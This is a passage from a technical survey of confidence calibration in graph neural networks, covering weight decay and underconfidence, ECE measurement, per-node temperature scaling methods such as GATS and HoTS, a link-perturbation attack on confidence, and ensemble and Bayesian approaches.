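of the prototype. With $R=1$ and $\delta=0.2$, this limit is 0.6 when half of the representation comes from such training nodes, and 1 when none of it does. In a two-layer network, $\rho$ is zero for any node more than two links away from them. This fits the larger errors that Hsu and colleagues found far from training nodes, but it is only an upper limit, and a distant node may still lie close to its prototype.

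Huang and colleagues also tested the explanation by changing the final layer's weight decay. They trained GCNs on four citation graphs with 20 labels per class and lowered the decay from 0.005 to 0.00005. The networks went from underconfident to confident, and calibration improved. When they chose the decay separately for each graph, the GAT's ECE fell from 15.6% to about 4% on Cora and from 21.2% to about 7% on CoraFull. Accuracy rose in 18 of 24 comparisons with the original networks and fell by less than half a percentage point in the other six. Changing the decay in every layer was less effective on Cora and lowered accuracy.

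Lower weight decay may explain only part of the improvement. For the GCN on CiteSeer, the listed settings reduce it only from 0.0005 to 0.00045, yet the ECE fell from 12.5% to below 5%. A 10% cut seems too small for such a large change. The network's width, learning rate and dropout were also selected for each graph, so these may have contributed. The stepwise experiment is better evidence that decay affects confidence, because it varied the decay over a factor of 100.

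### Training settings or the graph

A GCN can also change from underconfident to overconfident as training continues. Liu and colleagues tracked a four-layer GCN on Cora with a weight decay of 0.0005. Its accuracy and NLL had settled by about epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when it was still underconfident. It became overconfident between epochs 200 and 300, and by epoch 400 its ECE had risen to 7.8%, with little change in accuracy. With a slightly stronger decay of 0.00075, the ECE stayed near its best value.

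The weight decay that Hsu and colleagues used may help explain their Coauthor Physics exception. They set it to 0.0005 on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed and used none on the other graphs, including Coauthor Physics. Before any correction, the ECE was between 7% and 23% on the three graphs with decay and below 7% on all those without it, including CoraFull, which they added for later experiments.

This pattern is suggestive, but the graphs also differ in other ways. PubMed and Computers have almost the same homophily (79%) and are broadly similar in size, yet the GCN's ECE was 7.2% on PubMed and 3.0% on Computers. The difference could come from weight decay or from the number of links per node, which is about eight times as high in Computers. Training on both graphs with and without weight decay would help separate these explanations.

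Given these results, message passing alone is unlikely to make a network underconfident. Much of the underconfidence seems to come from how GNNs are usually trained, with few labels, weight decay and early stopping. But weight decay alone cannot explain why GNNs differ from image classifiers, which are often trained with it too.

The graph still affects whether the network is overconfident or underconfident on a given node. Liu and colleagues grouped nodes by the share of their neighbours that belong to the same true class and compared accuracy with confidence within each group. This avoids the problem with the bin-based errors of Hsu and colleagues. The network was underconfident on nodes with many same-class neighbours and overconfident on nodes with few. Message passing could explain this pattern. For example, a physics paper that cites mostly biology papers takes on their features, so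 the network may confidently give it the wrong class.

A model that is underconfident overall can thus be overconfident about a minority of its nodes. Weaker weight decay on the final layer would tend to raise confidence everywhere, which would help the underconfident nodes but probably make the overconfident ones worse. This part of the problem has no counterpart for photographs classified independently, and better training settings are unlikely to remove it.

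### Splits, bins and the limits of a fixed graph

Published ECE figures depend on more than the network and the graph. Four studies measured a GCN on Cora without any correction.

| Study | Training papers | Bins | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira and colleagues | 1,208 | 15 | 86.0% | 4.8% |
| Hsu and colleagues | about 270 | 15 | not reported | 13.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 140 | 20 | 81.5% | 13.5% |
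| Liu and colleagues | 140 | 15 | 81.4% | 23.5% |

The study with the most labels has the lowest error, but the number of labels can't explain the gap of 10 percentage points between the last two rows, which also have the same accuracy. Training settings are the more likely cause. Liu and colleagues found, for instance, that wider networks were generally better calibrated.

More labels don't always reduce the ECE. When Huang and colleagues increased the labels per class from 20 to 60, the GCN's ECE fell from 13.5% to 9.4% on Cora. On CoraFull it rose from 19.9% to 23.4%, while accuracy improved from 62.0% to 66.7%. If nearly all of the CoraFull ECE comes from underconfidence, mean confidence stayed at about 42% to 43%, which would mean calibration got worse because accuracy rose while confidence barely changed.

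The number of bins has little effect on the ECE of uncorrected networks. If a model is underconfident in every bin, all the gaps have the same sign, and they add up to overall accuracy minus mean confidence however the bins are drawn. The choice between 15 and 20 bins therefore explains little of the difference between the studies in the table. The number matters more when the errors are small or have both signs. Hsu and colleagues also calculated a smoothed version of the ECE that needs no bins. For the GCN on Cora, it was 13.4%, close to the 13.0% from 15 bins. After temperature scaling, the two figures were 3.2% and 3.9%, a much larger relative difference. The choice of bins hardly affects the finding of underconfidence, but it could change the ranking of correction methods whose errors are all around 3% or 4%.

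The class proportions in the test set can have a larger effect. About two thirds of the labelled Friendster users are single, so Teixeira and colleagues trained their networks to give each class equal weight. The same GCN had an ECE of 4.4% when the test also weighted the classes equally and 11.0% with their natural proportions. Temperature scaling lowered the first figure by about a tenth of a percentage point and the second by even less.

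Results also vary with the choice of training nodes. Hsu and colleagues trained each network 75 times, with different splits of the nodes and different starting weights. The GCN's ECE on Cora averaged 13.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, so a single run gives an unreliable estimate of the average. All 75 runs used the same papers and citations, so their spread does not show how much the ECE would differ on another citation network.

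More recent work measures calibration within groups of nodes as well as over the whole graph. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) claims to be the first systematic analysis of differences between groups, although Liu and colleagues had already compared groups in 2022. Its method searches for badly calibrated groups automatically, without assuming which nodes are the problem, such as those with many links. *HoTS* (2026), which adjusts confidence according to homophily, reports errors separately for nodes with different numbers of links. It covers 18 graphs, both homophilous and heterophilous, and uses 20% of the nodes for training. On Cora that is about 540 training nodes, almost four times the usual 140.

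The wider range of graphs matters because the early measurements came mainly from homophilous ones, and Hsu and colleagues warn that their five factors may not hold on other kinds of graph. On three heterophilous graphs, Huang and colleagues measured an ECE between 11.7% and 13.8% for the GCN. Their full method, which raises confidence, reduced the ECE to between 6.0% and 7.3%, so the GCN was probably underconfident overall on these graphs too.

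A low error in every group would still leave the uncertainty of individual nodes unknown. If a model gives 100 papers a confidence of 0.8 and classifies 80 correctly, it is calibrated on them. Each paper might have had an 80% chance of belonging to the predicted class, or half might have had a 100% chance and the other half a 60% chance. A benchmark with one recorded class per paper cannot distinguish these cases unless some other feature of the papers separates the two halves.

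## Comparisons of methods that correct confidence after training

Temperature scaling leaves a trained network unchanged and divides every node's logits $z_i$ by the same temperature $T$:

$$\hat p_i = \operatorname{softmax}(z_i/T).$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while a temperature above 1 makes them more even. Neither changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

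Researchers choose the temperature that minimises the NLL on labelled nodes outside the training set. Suppose these nodes are 100 papers in two classes, and the two logits of every paper differ by 1. The network then has a confidence of 0.73 in each prediction, but 80 of the 100 predictions are correct. The NLL is lowest when the confidence is also 0.80, which requires a logit difference of ln 4, or about 1.39. The fitted temperature is therefore 1/1.39 = 0.72, and it lowers the NLL from 0.513 to 0.500.

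### One temperature per node

Now suppose that 50 of these papers have neighbours that mostly share the predicted class, and the network classifies 48 correctly. The other 50 have mixed neighbours, and the network classifies 32 correctly. Because all the papers have the same logits, temperature scaling gives each a confidence of 0.80, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Separate temperatures of 0.31 and 1.74 would give the groups confidences of 0.96 and 0.64 and lower the NLL from 0.500 to 0.411. The ECE is already zero with one temperature, so it would not change.

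Wang and colleagues used a similar pair of nodes to argue for CaGCN (2021), which computes the temperatures with a second GCN. This GCN takes the first network's logits as input, passes messages along the same links and outputs one number per node. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^x)$, turns that number into a positive temperature. Message passing smooths the output, so neighbours tend to receive similar temperatures.

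To justify the smoothing, Wang and colleagues added up the differences in confidence across every link in Cora. The total was 240 before correction, 172 with a single temperature and 165 with CaGCN, which they took as evidence that neighbours should have similar confidence. Part of the fall could come from higher confidence alone, because values near 1 can differ only slightly. With two classes, for example, a temperature of 0.5 raises confidences of 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.988 and 0.997.

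Hsu and colleagues designed graph attention temperature scaling (GATS) around the five factors they had linked to miscalibration. Its temperature for node $i$ is

$$T_i = T_0 + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8}\operatorname{softplus}\Big(\omega\,\Delta_i + \sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}\,\gamma_j\,\tau_j^{h}\Big).$$

Here $T_0$ is an offset for the whole graph, and $\omega$ scales $\Delta_i$, the confidence of node $i$ relative to its neighbours. The inner sum covers the node itself and its neighbours. Each contributes a number $\tau_j^h$ computed from its sorted logits, which reflects how concentrated the node's prediction is but not which class is most likely. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger when the logits of $i$ and $j$ are similar, and $\gamma_j$ is a learned factor for training nodes and their direct neighbours. GATS repeats the calculation with eight sets of weights and averages the results, which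 takes only 60 parameters on Cora.

Three other methods use different information about the neighbourhood. Ratio-binned scaling (RBS), from Liu and colleagues, estimates each node's share of same-class neighbours, groups nodes by that share, and fits one temperature per group. GETS combines several GNNs that receive different inputs, and learns how much weight to give each one when correcting a node's confidence. WATS computes temperatures from graph wavelets, which describe the structure around a node at several distances.

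Hsu and colleagues tested GATS on GCNs and GATs trained on eight graphs. GATS had the lowest ECE in 14 of the 16 cases, but it was usually only slightly lower than with one temperature for all nodes. For the GCN on Cora, the ECE was 3.6% with GATS and 3.9% with one temperature. The largest gain was for the GCN on CoraFull, where the ECE was 3.8% with GATS and 5.5% with one temperature. CaGCN was less reliable and gave a higher ECE than no correction in seven of the 16 cases.

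### How the temperature should depend on homophily

All of these methods learn the effect of the neighbourhood from data. In *HoTS* (September 2026), Tae, Hwang and Lee instead derive a rule for how the temperature should vary with homophily.

They start by proving that logits alone are not enough, which generalises the example of the 100 papers. Let $\tau = 1/T$. For given logits, the expected NLL is a convex function of $\tau$, so it has a single minimum unless the logits are all equal. If two nodes have the same logits but different homophily, and their minima lie at different values of $\tau$, a rule that uses only the logits must miss at least one of them. When the minima are close together, the avoidable loss is approximately

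$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\kappa\,(\tau^*-\bar\tau)^2\big],$$

where $\tau^*$ is the best value for a node's logits and homophily, $\bar\tau$ is a weighted average of $\tau^*$ over nodes with the same logits, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss at the minimum.

This proof would work for any property that separates reliable from unreliable nodes, such as the distance to the nearest labelled paper, so the case for homophily in particular depends on measurements. Tae and colleagues measured how strongly several properties correlate with correct predictions after controlling for confidence and number of links. The correlation was 0.38 for homophily, 0.04 for clustering (the tendency of a node's neighbours to link to each other) and close to zero for PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. However, they calculated homophily from the true test labels, which a correction method can't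 use.

To find the form of the rule, they use the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), a random graph whose nodes have features. It has $K$ equally common classes. Two nodes link with one probability if they share a class and with another if they don't, and a node's features are its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The derivation needs further assumptions:

- The class means are all equally far apart.
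- Every node has exactly $d$ neighbours. A share $h$ belongs to its own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The network is a single GCN layer without a nonlinear function, which averages a node's features with those of its neighbours.

It helps to rescale homophily so that 0 means a random neighbourhood and 1 means that all neighbours share the node's class:

$$\tilde h = \frac{Kh-1}{K-1}.$$

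Let $m_c$ be the mean of class $c$, measured from the average of all the class means. A node of class $c$ contributes one copy of $m_c$ to the sum of features, and its same-class neighbours contribute $dh$ copies. The means of the other classes add up to $-m_c$, so the remaining neighbours contribute $-d(1-h)/(K-1)$ copies. Dividing the total by $d+1$ gives the expected average,

$$\frac{1+d\tilde h}{d+1}\,m_c.$$

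Averaging also reduces the variance of the noise to $\sigma^2/(d+1)$.

Now let $\bar x$ be the node's averaged features, measured from the same origin, and let $\rho$ be the length of each $m_c$. The score $s_c = m_c\cdot\bar x/\rho$ measures how well the features match class $c$. Since the classes are equally common and the vectors $m_c$ equally long, the terms that don't depend on the class cancel in Bayes' rule. The correct probabilities are $\operatorname{softmax}(s/T)$, with

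$$T = \frac{\sigma^2}{\rho\,(1+d\tilde h)}.$$

In a graph with seven classes, as in Cora, and a mean degree of 4, a node with 90% same-class neighbours has $\tilde h = 0.88$ and $1+d\tilde h = 4.53$. For a node with 40% same-class neighbours, these values are 0.30 and 2.20, so it needs 4.53/2.20 = 2.06 times the temperature of the first. If the first node has a temperature of 1 and one class scores 3 points above each of the other six, its confidence should be 0.77. With the same scores, the second node's confidence should be 0.42.

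When $d\tilde h$ is large, the temperature is roughly proportional to $1/\tilde h$. HoTS builds on this approximation, although for these two nodes it gives a ratio of 2.94 instead of 2.06. The exact formula can also give a negative temperature. With two classes and four neighbours, this happens when fewer than 37.5% of the neighbours share the node's class. The class with the lower score is then more likely, and no positive temperature can correct that.

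The practical method sets

$$T_i = T_{\text{base}} + \frac{\beta\sqrt{2K\ln K\,(1-e_i)}}{(|\hat h_i|+0.02)^{\alpha}},$$

where $e_i$ is the entropy of the node's prediction as a share of its maximum. The numerator is larger for more confident predictions. The estimate $\hat h_i$ of the node's rescaled homophily comes from a small GCN trained on labelled nodes with labelled neighbours. Only $T_{\text{base}}$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ have to be fitted on the validation nodes. Because the formula uses the absolute value of $\hat h_i$, it treats values of −0.5 and 0.5 alike, which keeps the temperature positive but has no basis in the theory.

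The simplified law implies an exponent $\alpha$ of 1, but errors in estimated homophily weaken the apparent relation between homophily and temperature. In simulations, the fitted exponent fell from 1.009 without noise to 0.182 with the most noise. On real graphs, fixing $\alpha$ at 1 raised the mean ECE from 4.79% to 5.90%. Real graphs also have unequal classes, and real GNNs have nonlinear layers, so Tae and colleagues describe the theory as a motivation for their formula, not an exact rule.

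### Results on 18 graphs

Tae and colleagues compared HoTS with eight other corrections on GCNs and GATs, with ten runs for each network and graph. They fitted the corrections on 10% of the nodes and tested them on 70%. The table shows the ECE in per cent, averaged over both networks.

| Graph | Group | Uncorrected | One temperature | CaGCN | GATS | HoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Homophilous | 19.64 | 3.14 | 4.12 | 2.99 | 2.50 |
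| CiteSeer | Homophilous | 18.57 | 3.04 | 4.81 | 3.19 | 3.50 |
| PubMed | Homophilous | 12.15 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| CoraFull | Homophilous | 32.93 | 2.76 | 2.56 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
| Computers | Homophilous | 5.86 | 2.19 | 1.39 | 1.91 | 1.76 |
| Photo | Homophilous | 4.31 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| Coauthor CS | Homophilous | 2.72 | 2.26 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 1.51 |
| Coauthor Physics | Homophilous | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
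| Texas | Heterophilous | 21.86 | 21.64 | 20.33 | 17.85 | 15.37 |
| Cornell | Heterophilous | 20.13 | 20.05 | 15.93 | 18.58 | 14.28 |
| Wisconsin | Heterophilous | 19.31 | 19.06 | 18.77 | 17.83 | 14.67 |
| Chameleon | Heterophilous | 11.50 | 11.58 | 9.20 | 10.67 | 9.06 |
| Squirrel | Heterophilous | 6.19 | 6.19 | 4.38 | 5.87 | 4.97 |
| Actor | Heterophilous | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.37 | 2.52 | 2.49 |
| Roman-Empire | Heterophilous | 12.27 | 2.64 | 2.80 | 2.84 | 4.36 |
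| Tolokers | Heterophilous | 4.30 | 4.22 | 2.67 | 3.75 | 3.25 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Large | 5.06 | 2.65 | 1.82 | 2.63 | 1.53 |
| Reddit | Large | 5.35 | 1.68 | 0.94 | out of memory | 1.25 |
| Mean | | 11.43 | 6.04 | 5.43 | 5.79 | 4.79 |

On the eight homophilous graphs, scaling with a single temperature lowers the mean ECE from 12.2% to 2.1%, and HoTS lowers it to 1.9%. On the eight heterophilous graphs, a single temperature lowers the mean ECE from 12.3% to 11.0%. Almost all of that reduction comes from Roman-Empire, and the average effect on the other seven graphs is less than 0.1 percentage points. A method designed for independent inputs can therefore remove most of the calibration error on many homophilous graphs but almost none on some heterophilous ones.

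Heterophily alone doesn't make temperature scaling fail. On the Roman-Empire dataset, where edge homophily is only 0.05, a single temperature lowers the ECE from 12.27% to 2.64% and beats HoTS. A single temperature can correct any error in confidence that most nodes share, regardless of the graph's structure.

Three very small graphs, Texas and Cornell with 183 nodes each and Wisconsin with 251, account for 73% of HoTS's advantage in mean ECE over one temperature. Without them, the mean ECE is 3.2% with one temperature and 2.8% with either HoTS or CaGCN. Texas has only about 128 test nodes, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 10% by chance if its predictions were spread over ten bins.

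The fitting procedure may also have disadvantaged the single temperature. Tae and colleagues fit each correction on the validation nodes but keep the version with the lowest loss on the training nodes. Networks are usually more accurate on the nodes they trained on, so this rule favours high confidence. If a network is overconfident, a temperature that starts near 1 might hardly move, which could explain the unchanged results on Texas, Squirrel and Actor. HoTS may avoid this problem because it starts from higher temperatures.

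Homophily contributes little to the average improvement in calibration. When Tae and colleagues removed it from the formula, leaving only the entropy of the node's own prediction, the mean ECE rose from 4.79% to 4.83%. Nearly all of the average gain over a single temperature therefore comes from the entropy correction, which could be applied unchanged to independent inputs such as photographs.

Tae and colleagues left RBS and SimCalib out of the comparison because they could not find public code for either, though they consider them the closest earlier methods. RBS would have been especially informative because it also bases temperatures on the share of same-class neighbours. The more complex GETS and WATS had mean ECEs of 6.32% and 7.11%, worse than using one temperature for all nodes. GETS can also change predictions because it rescales each class separately, and it changed at least one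 prediction in 98.6% of its runs.

GATS did not repeat its success on CoraFull, where its ECE was almost the same as that of scaling with a single temperature. However, the uncorrected GCN had an ECE of 28.5% in this comparison and 6.5% in that of Hsu and colleagues, who trained it without weight decay. Rankings of correction methods can therefore depend on how the network was trained.

A correction can also lower the overall ECE while raising it for some groups of nodes. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* reports that applying GATS to a GCN on PubMed lowered the overall ECE but raised it among the quarter of nodes with the most links. The network was underconfident on the graph as a whole but overconfident in its most confident predictions for these nodes. GATS and the other corrections tested raised confidence in those predictions too.

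### Deciding which predictions to keep

In selective classification, the model predicts only for the nodes it is most confident about and leaves the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of nodes for which it predicts. Selective classification depends on how the nodes are ranked by confidence, so a large improvement in ECE may not improve it.

Using one temperature for all nodes can slightly change their order by confidence when there are three or more classes. Suppose node A has logits of 2, 0 and 0, and node B has 1.5, 0 and −10. Their confidences are 0.79 and 0.82, so B ranks higher. With a temperature of 0.5, they become 0.96 and 0.95, so A ranks higher.

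| Coverage | Uncorrected | One temperature | HoTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67.39% | 67.39% | 67.39% |
| 90% | 70.01% | 70.08% | 70.15% |
| 80% | 71.94% | 72.05% | 72.11% |
| 70% | 73.60% | 73.73% | 73.81% |

These accuracies from Tae and colleagues are averages over the 18 graphs. Without any correction, leaving out the least confident fifth of predictions (80% coverage) raises accuracy by 4.55 percentage points. HoTS adds another 0.17 points, or about two more correct predictions per 1,000. This is only 0.06 points more than a single temperature adds. HTS, which uses the entropy of a node's own prediction and no graph information, reaches 72.13%, slightly better than HoTS. A perfect ranking could reach up to 84%, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

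Correction matters more when a user accepts only predictions above a fixed confidence threshold, because underconfidence then leads the user to reject many correct predictions, even if the confidence scores rank predictions perfectly.

### A newer comparison

In *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, Huang (November 2026) compared 12 methods, this time including RBS, on seven homophilous graphs. Huang's own method, ISTS, computes each node's temperature from a weighted sum of 11 properties, including the node's confidence, its agreement with its neighbours and its distance from the nearest training node. A penalty on the weights pulls the method towards a single temperature when the data don't support anything more complex.

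The table gives the average rank of nine of the methods over GCNs and GATs on the seven graphs, where 1 is best.

| Method | Rank by ECE | Rank by NLL |
|---|---|---|
| GATS | 3.21 | 4.64 |
| ISTS | 3.64 | 2.86 |
| HTS | 4.64 | 5.07 |
| WATS | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| HoTS | 6.64 | 5.36 |
| RBS | 7.71 | 8.50 |
| One temperature | 8.14 | 8.64 |
| CaGCN | 9.50 | 10.14 |
| GETS | 10.14 | 10.57 |

HoTS ranks seventh of the 12 by ECE, although it came first in its developers' own comparison. This could be because Huang adapted the HoTS code to another software library, fitted the corrections on 5% of the nodes instead of 10%, and used none of the heterophilous graphs that gave HoTS much of its advantage. WATS does far better in Huang's comparison than in the HoTS one. Huang trained it until its loss on the calibration nodes stopped improving, which worked better than the alternative stopping rule. How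 researchers fit a method can matter as much as which method they choose.

The gains over a single temperature are small in absolute terms. ISTS lowers the NLL by 1.8% on average and the ECE from 2.14% to 1.89%. In 114 of 210 runs it selected the strongest penalty, which makes the temperatures nearly constant, so the calibration nodes in those runs did not justify different temperatures.

Huang found a larger role for graph structure than Tae and colleagues did. Using only the node's own confidence and entropy improved NLL by 0.63%, so graph information accounts for about two thirds of the 1.8% gain. The findings may differ partly because of the measure used, since ECE can fail to reflect an improvement within a bin, as it did with the 100 papers. Some groups of nodes also have large errors that barely affect the average. On Computers and Photo, nodes at least three links from a training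 node were still 16 to 27 percentage points overconfident after temperature scaling, and ISTS reduced this to between 8 and 18 points.

Methods that fit different temperatures for different nodes also need enough labels. On the three citation networks, Huang kept only a tenth of the calibration nodes, or 14 on Cora. The NLL was then 0.827 for ISTS and 0.643 for a single temperature. With half of the nodes, or 67 on Cora, the two methods were about equal. Huang recommends a single temperature, or a simple extension of it, when there are fewer than about 100 calibration nodes. By that rule, Texas had too few validation nodes for HoTS, with about 18.

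Huang had changed ISTS after seeing early test results, so a further test used four new graphs and a protocol fixed in advance. ISTS again ranked first by NLL on the three homophilous graphs, but its average rank by ECE was 8.17 out of 13, counting the uncorrected network as a method. On Amazon-ratings, the only heterophilous graph, every method's NLL was within 0.7% of the NLL from using a single temperature. This contrasts with the large gains on Texas and suggests that heterophilous graphs differ too much from one another for a general recommendation.

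### Random changes to the links

Tae and colleagues also randomly added or removed links, up to 50% of the total, and refitted both corrections on each altered graph. On Cora, ECE rose by about the same amount for both, from 2.27% to 3.03% with HoTS and from 3.39% to 4.16% with a single temperature. HoTS was more robust on Coauthor CS and less robust on CiteSeer.

On the heterophilous Chameleon graph, random changes improved calibration, lowering the ECE from 9.58% to 5.36% with HoTS and from 12.61% to 3.29% with one temperature. The predictions may not have become more useful, since they may just have moved closer to guesses, as on Friendster. Refitting the correction after the changes also makes the test easier than real use, where the links may change after researchers have fitted it.

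### Attacks on confidence

In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which someone chooses links to change so that a node's confidence shifts but its predicted class does not. Accuracy stays the same, so the operator may not notice the attack. In their example, a fraudster adds links that lower a fraud score from 99% to 60%. The system still classifies the account as fraudulent, but the score may be too low for it to act without a human check.

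The attacker knows the network's outputs and gradients but can change only links attached to the target node. The attack lowers confidence by searching for changes that make the class probabilities more equal. It avoids links that are likely to change the predicted class, and if the class changes anyway, it searches for further changes that restore it. It also tracks several altered graphs at once, since the best single change may leave no useful change to make next.

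In a test on 100 nodes, the attack succeeded every time and lowered confidence by an average of 0.36. Changing the target's links at random also succeeded every time and lowered confidence by an average of 0.24, so about two thirds of the effect required no knowledge of the network.

Dang and colleagues compared how well existing corrections worked under attack, but did not develop a defence of their own. The corrections included DCGC, which reweights the links in the input graph to favour informative ones. The table shows the ECE in per cent before and after the attack that lowers confidence, except for GATS, which has only the value after.

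| Graph | One temperature | CaGCN | DCGC | GATS, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.5 → 8.9 | 1.9 → 10.8 | 4.7 → 2.8 | 12.5 |
| CoraML | 1.6 → 6.9 | 1.9 → 9.5 | 1.8 → 3.0 | 11.2 |
| CiteSeer | 4.7 → 10.0 | 3.4 → 11.3 | 5.4 → 5.8 | 11.6 |
| PubMed | 5.5 → 13.5 | 13.0 → 15.2 | 5.5 → 6.5 | 15.1 |

The values before the attack come from a separate experiment on raising confidence, so small differences may be due to chance. DCGC was clearly the most robust of the four methods. CaGCN and GATS ended with a higher ECE than using a single temperature did on all four graphs, even though CaGCN had the lowest starting ECE on Cora and CiteSeer. This is possibly because the altered links affect these two methods twice, first through the network's logits and then through the temperature.

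Dang and colleagues also calculate how much an ideal attack could raise the ECE. If it lowered every confidence to $1/K$ without changing any predicted class, the ECE would equal the accuracy minus $1/K$. For seven classes and an accuracy of 85%, that is 71%, far above the measured values. This kind of attack can therefore raise the ECE further for more accurate networks. Attacks that raise confidence have the opposite pattern under the usual ECE, although Dang and colleagues say the pattern is the same. If every confidence were 1, the ECE would equal the share of wrong predictions, which is smaller for more accurate networks.

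The attack had much less effect on Reddit, where nodes have almost 500 neighbours on average. After the attack, the ECE there was at most about 1.2% for every correction tested. An attacker limited to five changed links per target can replace most of the neighbourhood of a typical paper in Cora, but only about 1% of a typical node's neighbourhood in Reddit.

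## Ensembles and random sampling, tested on graphs

Temperature scaling adjusts the output of one trained network, so it can't show whether a second network, trained on the same papers from a different random start, would have made a different prediction. A deep ensemble can show this because it trains several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed training five copies of a network on the full training set, each with its own random initial weights and data order, and averaging their class probabilities. Training each copy on a random resample of the data gave worse results, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

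The gains on images were large. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using five copies instead of one lowered the NLL from 0.959 to 0.809 and the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%.

### Why disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty

Many functions fit a limited training set about equally well. They should agree on inputs close to the labelled examples, where the data determine the answer, and may differ elsewhere. More labels would rule out some of these functions, so their disagreement should shrink, as epistemic uncertainty should. An ensemble can use this disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty only if training from random starts reaches a wide enough range of the functions.

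Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The networks' predictions differed more for letters that looked unlike any digit. They differed least for the letter I, which resembles a 1. Agreement between the networks therefore doesn't prove that an input comes from a class they were trained on.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether random starts lead to different functions. They measured the share of test images on which two networks predicted different classes. Networks from different starts disagreed far more often than networks sampled around a single trained solution using dropout or random noise in the weights. The gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

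### Sampling from a single network

Five networks cost five times as much to train as one, so several graph methods create variation within a single network. In their survey, Wang and colleagues found that most Bayesian GNNs use Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout switched on at test time and averages the predictions from repeated runs. Edge dropping randomly removes links instead. For a GCN layer with representations $H$ and weights $W$, the two are

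$$\sigma\big(\hat A\,(Z\odot H)\,W\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\big(\operatorname{norm}(A\odot Z)\,H\,W\big),$$

where $Z$ is a random matrix of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $A$ records the links, and $\hat A$ and $\operatorname{norm}$ apply the GCN's neighbourhood weights.

In the three-paper graph from the first section, edge dropping produces a wide spread of predictions when neighbours conflict. Paper B has the value 1 and links to A, which has the value 2, and C, which has −6. After one averaging layer, B's predicted probability of being a physics paper is 0.27 with both links, 0.82 without the link to C and 0.08 without the link to A. If C has the value 3 instead, the three probabilities are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.88. It is less clear whether the wide spread is epistemic, because a paper that really belongs between two fields would show it no matter how many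 labels the network had.

Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling*, combined both methods in Graph DropConnect, which draws a separate mask for every link and every feature. They also showed why random masks have a Bayesian interpretation. If $z_{vu}$ is the mask on the message from node $u$ to node $v$, then

$$(z_{vu}\odot h_u)\,W = h_u\,\big(\operatorname{diag}(z_{vu})\,W\big).$$

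Masking a link's message has the same effect as giving that link its own random weight matrix. Each run therefore uses weights drawn from a distribution that approximates the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data. This equivalence doesn't show how accurate the approximation is.

To compare Graph DropConnect with Monte Carlo dropout, Hasanzadeh and colleagues measured the share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. Graph DropConnect had the higher share at every threshold for "certain" that they tried. At the highest threshold, every prediction counts as certain, so the share equals the accuracy. Their four-layer network was more accurate with Graph DropConnect than with dropout (82.2% against 78.2% on Cora), so part of Graph DropConnect's advantage on this measure comes from accuracy rather than better uncertainty estimates.

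A different kind of Bayesian GCN treats the graph itself as uncertain, because a recorded network may contain spurious links and lack real ones. In *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2018) fit a random-graph model in which nodes belong to overlapping communities. They draw new graphs from it, train a GCN with dropout on each, and average the predictions. Unlike edge dropping, this can add links that the original graph lacks. Their main finding was better classification when very few labels were available, which does not test the uncertainty estimates. *Non-Parametric Graph Learning for Bayesian Graph Neural Networks* (2020) argues that one family of random graphs may not fit every network and that the community model ignores node features and labels, so it replaces that model with one that uses both.

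Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, imitate an ensemble with random reference points called anchors. Their method, G-ΔUQ, draws a random anchor $c$ for each node and replaces the node's features $x$ with the pair $x-c$ and $c$. The pair contains the same information as $x$, but the network learns a slightly different function for each anchor. At test time, the method averages ten predictions, each made with a different anchor, and uses their spread to lower the confidence of the average.

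On versions of Cora in which the test papers differ from the training papers in their number of links, G-ΔUQ lowered the ECE from 34.8% to 14.1%. Where they differ in how that number relates to the class, it lowered the ECE from 30.7% to 13.0%. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. Adding GATS, fitted on papers from before the shift, raised the ECE again to 30.8% and 22.9%. A correction from the previous section can therefore undo much of the benefit if its calibration nodes don't resemble the test nodes, although some other corrections lowered the ECE further.

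The main results for Cora include no deep ensemble, so they don't show whether G-ΔUQ can replace one for node classification. Trivedi and colleagues did compare the two on whole graphs made from images of digits. When they rotated the images by 40 degrees, the ECE was 24.5% for a single network, 18.5% for an ensemble, 16.2% for G-ΔUQ and 11.4% for an ensemble of G-ΔUQ networks.

### Ensembles on eight datasets

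Vieira and colleagues tested the standard recipe on message-passing networks, with five members per ensemble and ten runs on each of their eight datasets.

They express the benefit of an ensemble as the likelihood ratio $\exp(\text{NLL}_{\text{single}}-\text{NLL}_{\text{ensemble}})$, the typical factor by which the ensemble raises the probability of the true label. The ImageNet figures above give $\exp(0.150)=1.16$, a gain of 16%. The gains in the table are calculated from the mean NLLs.

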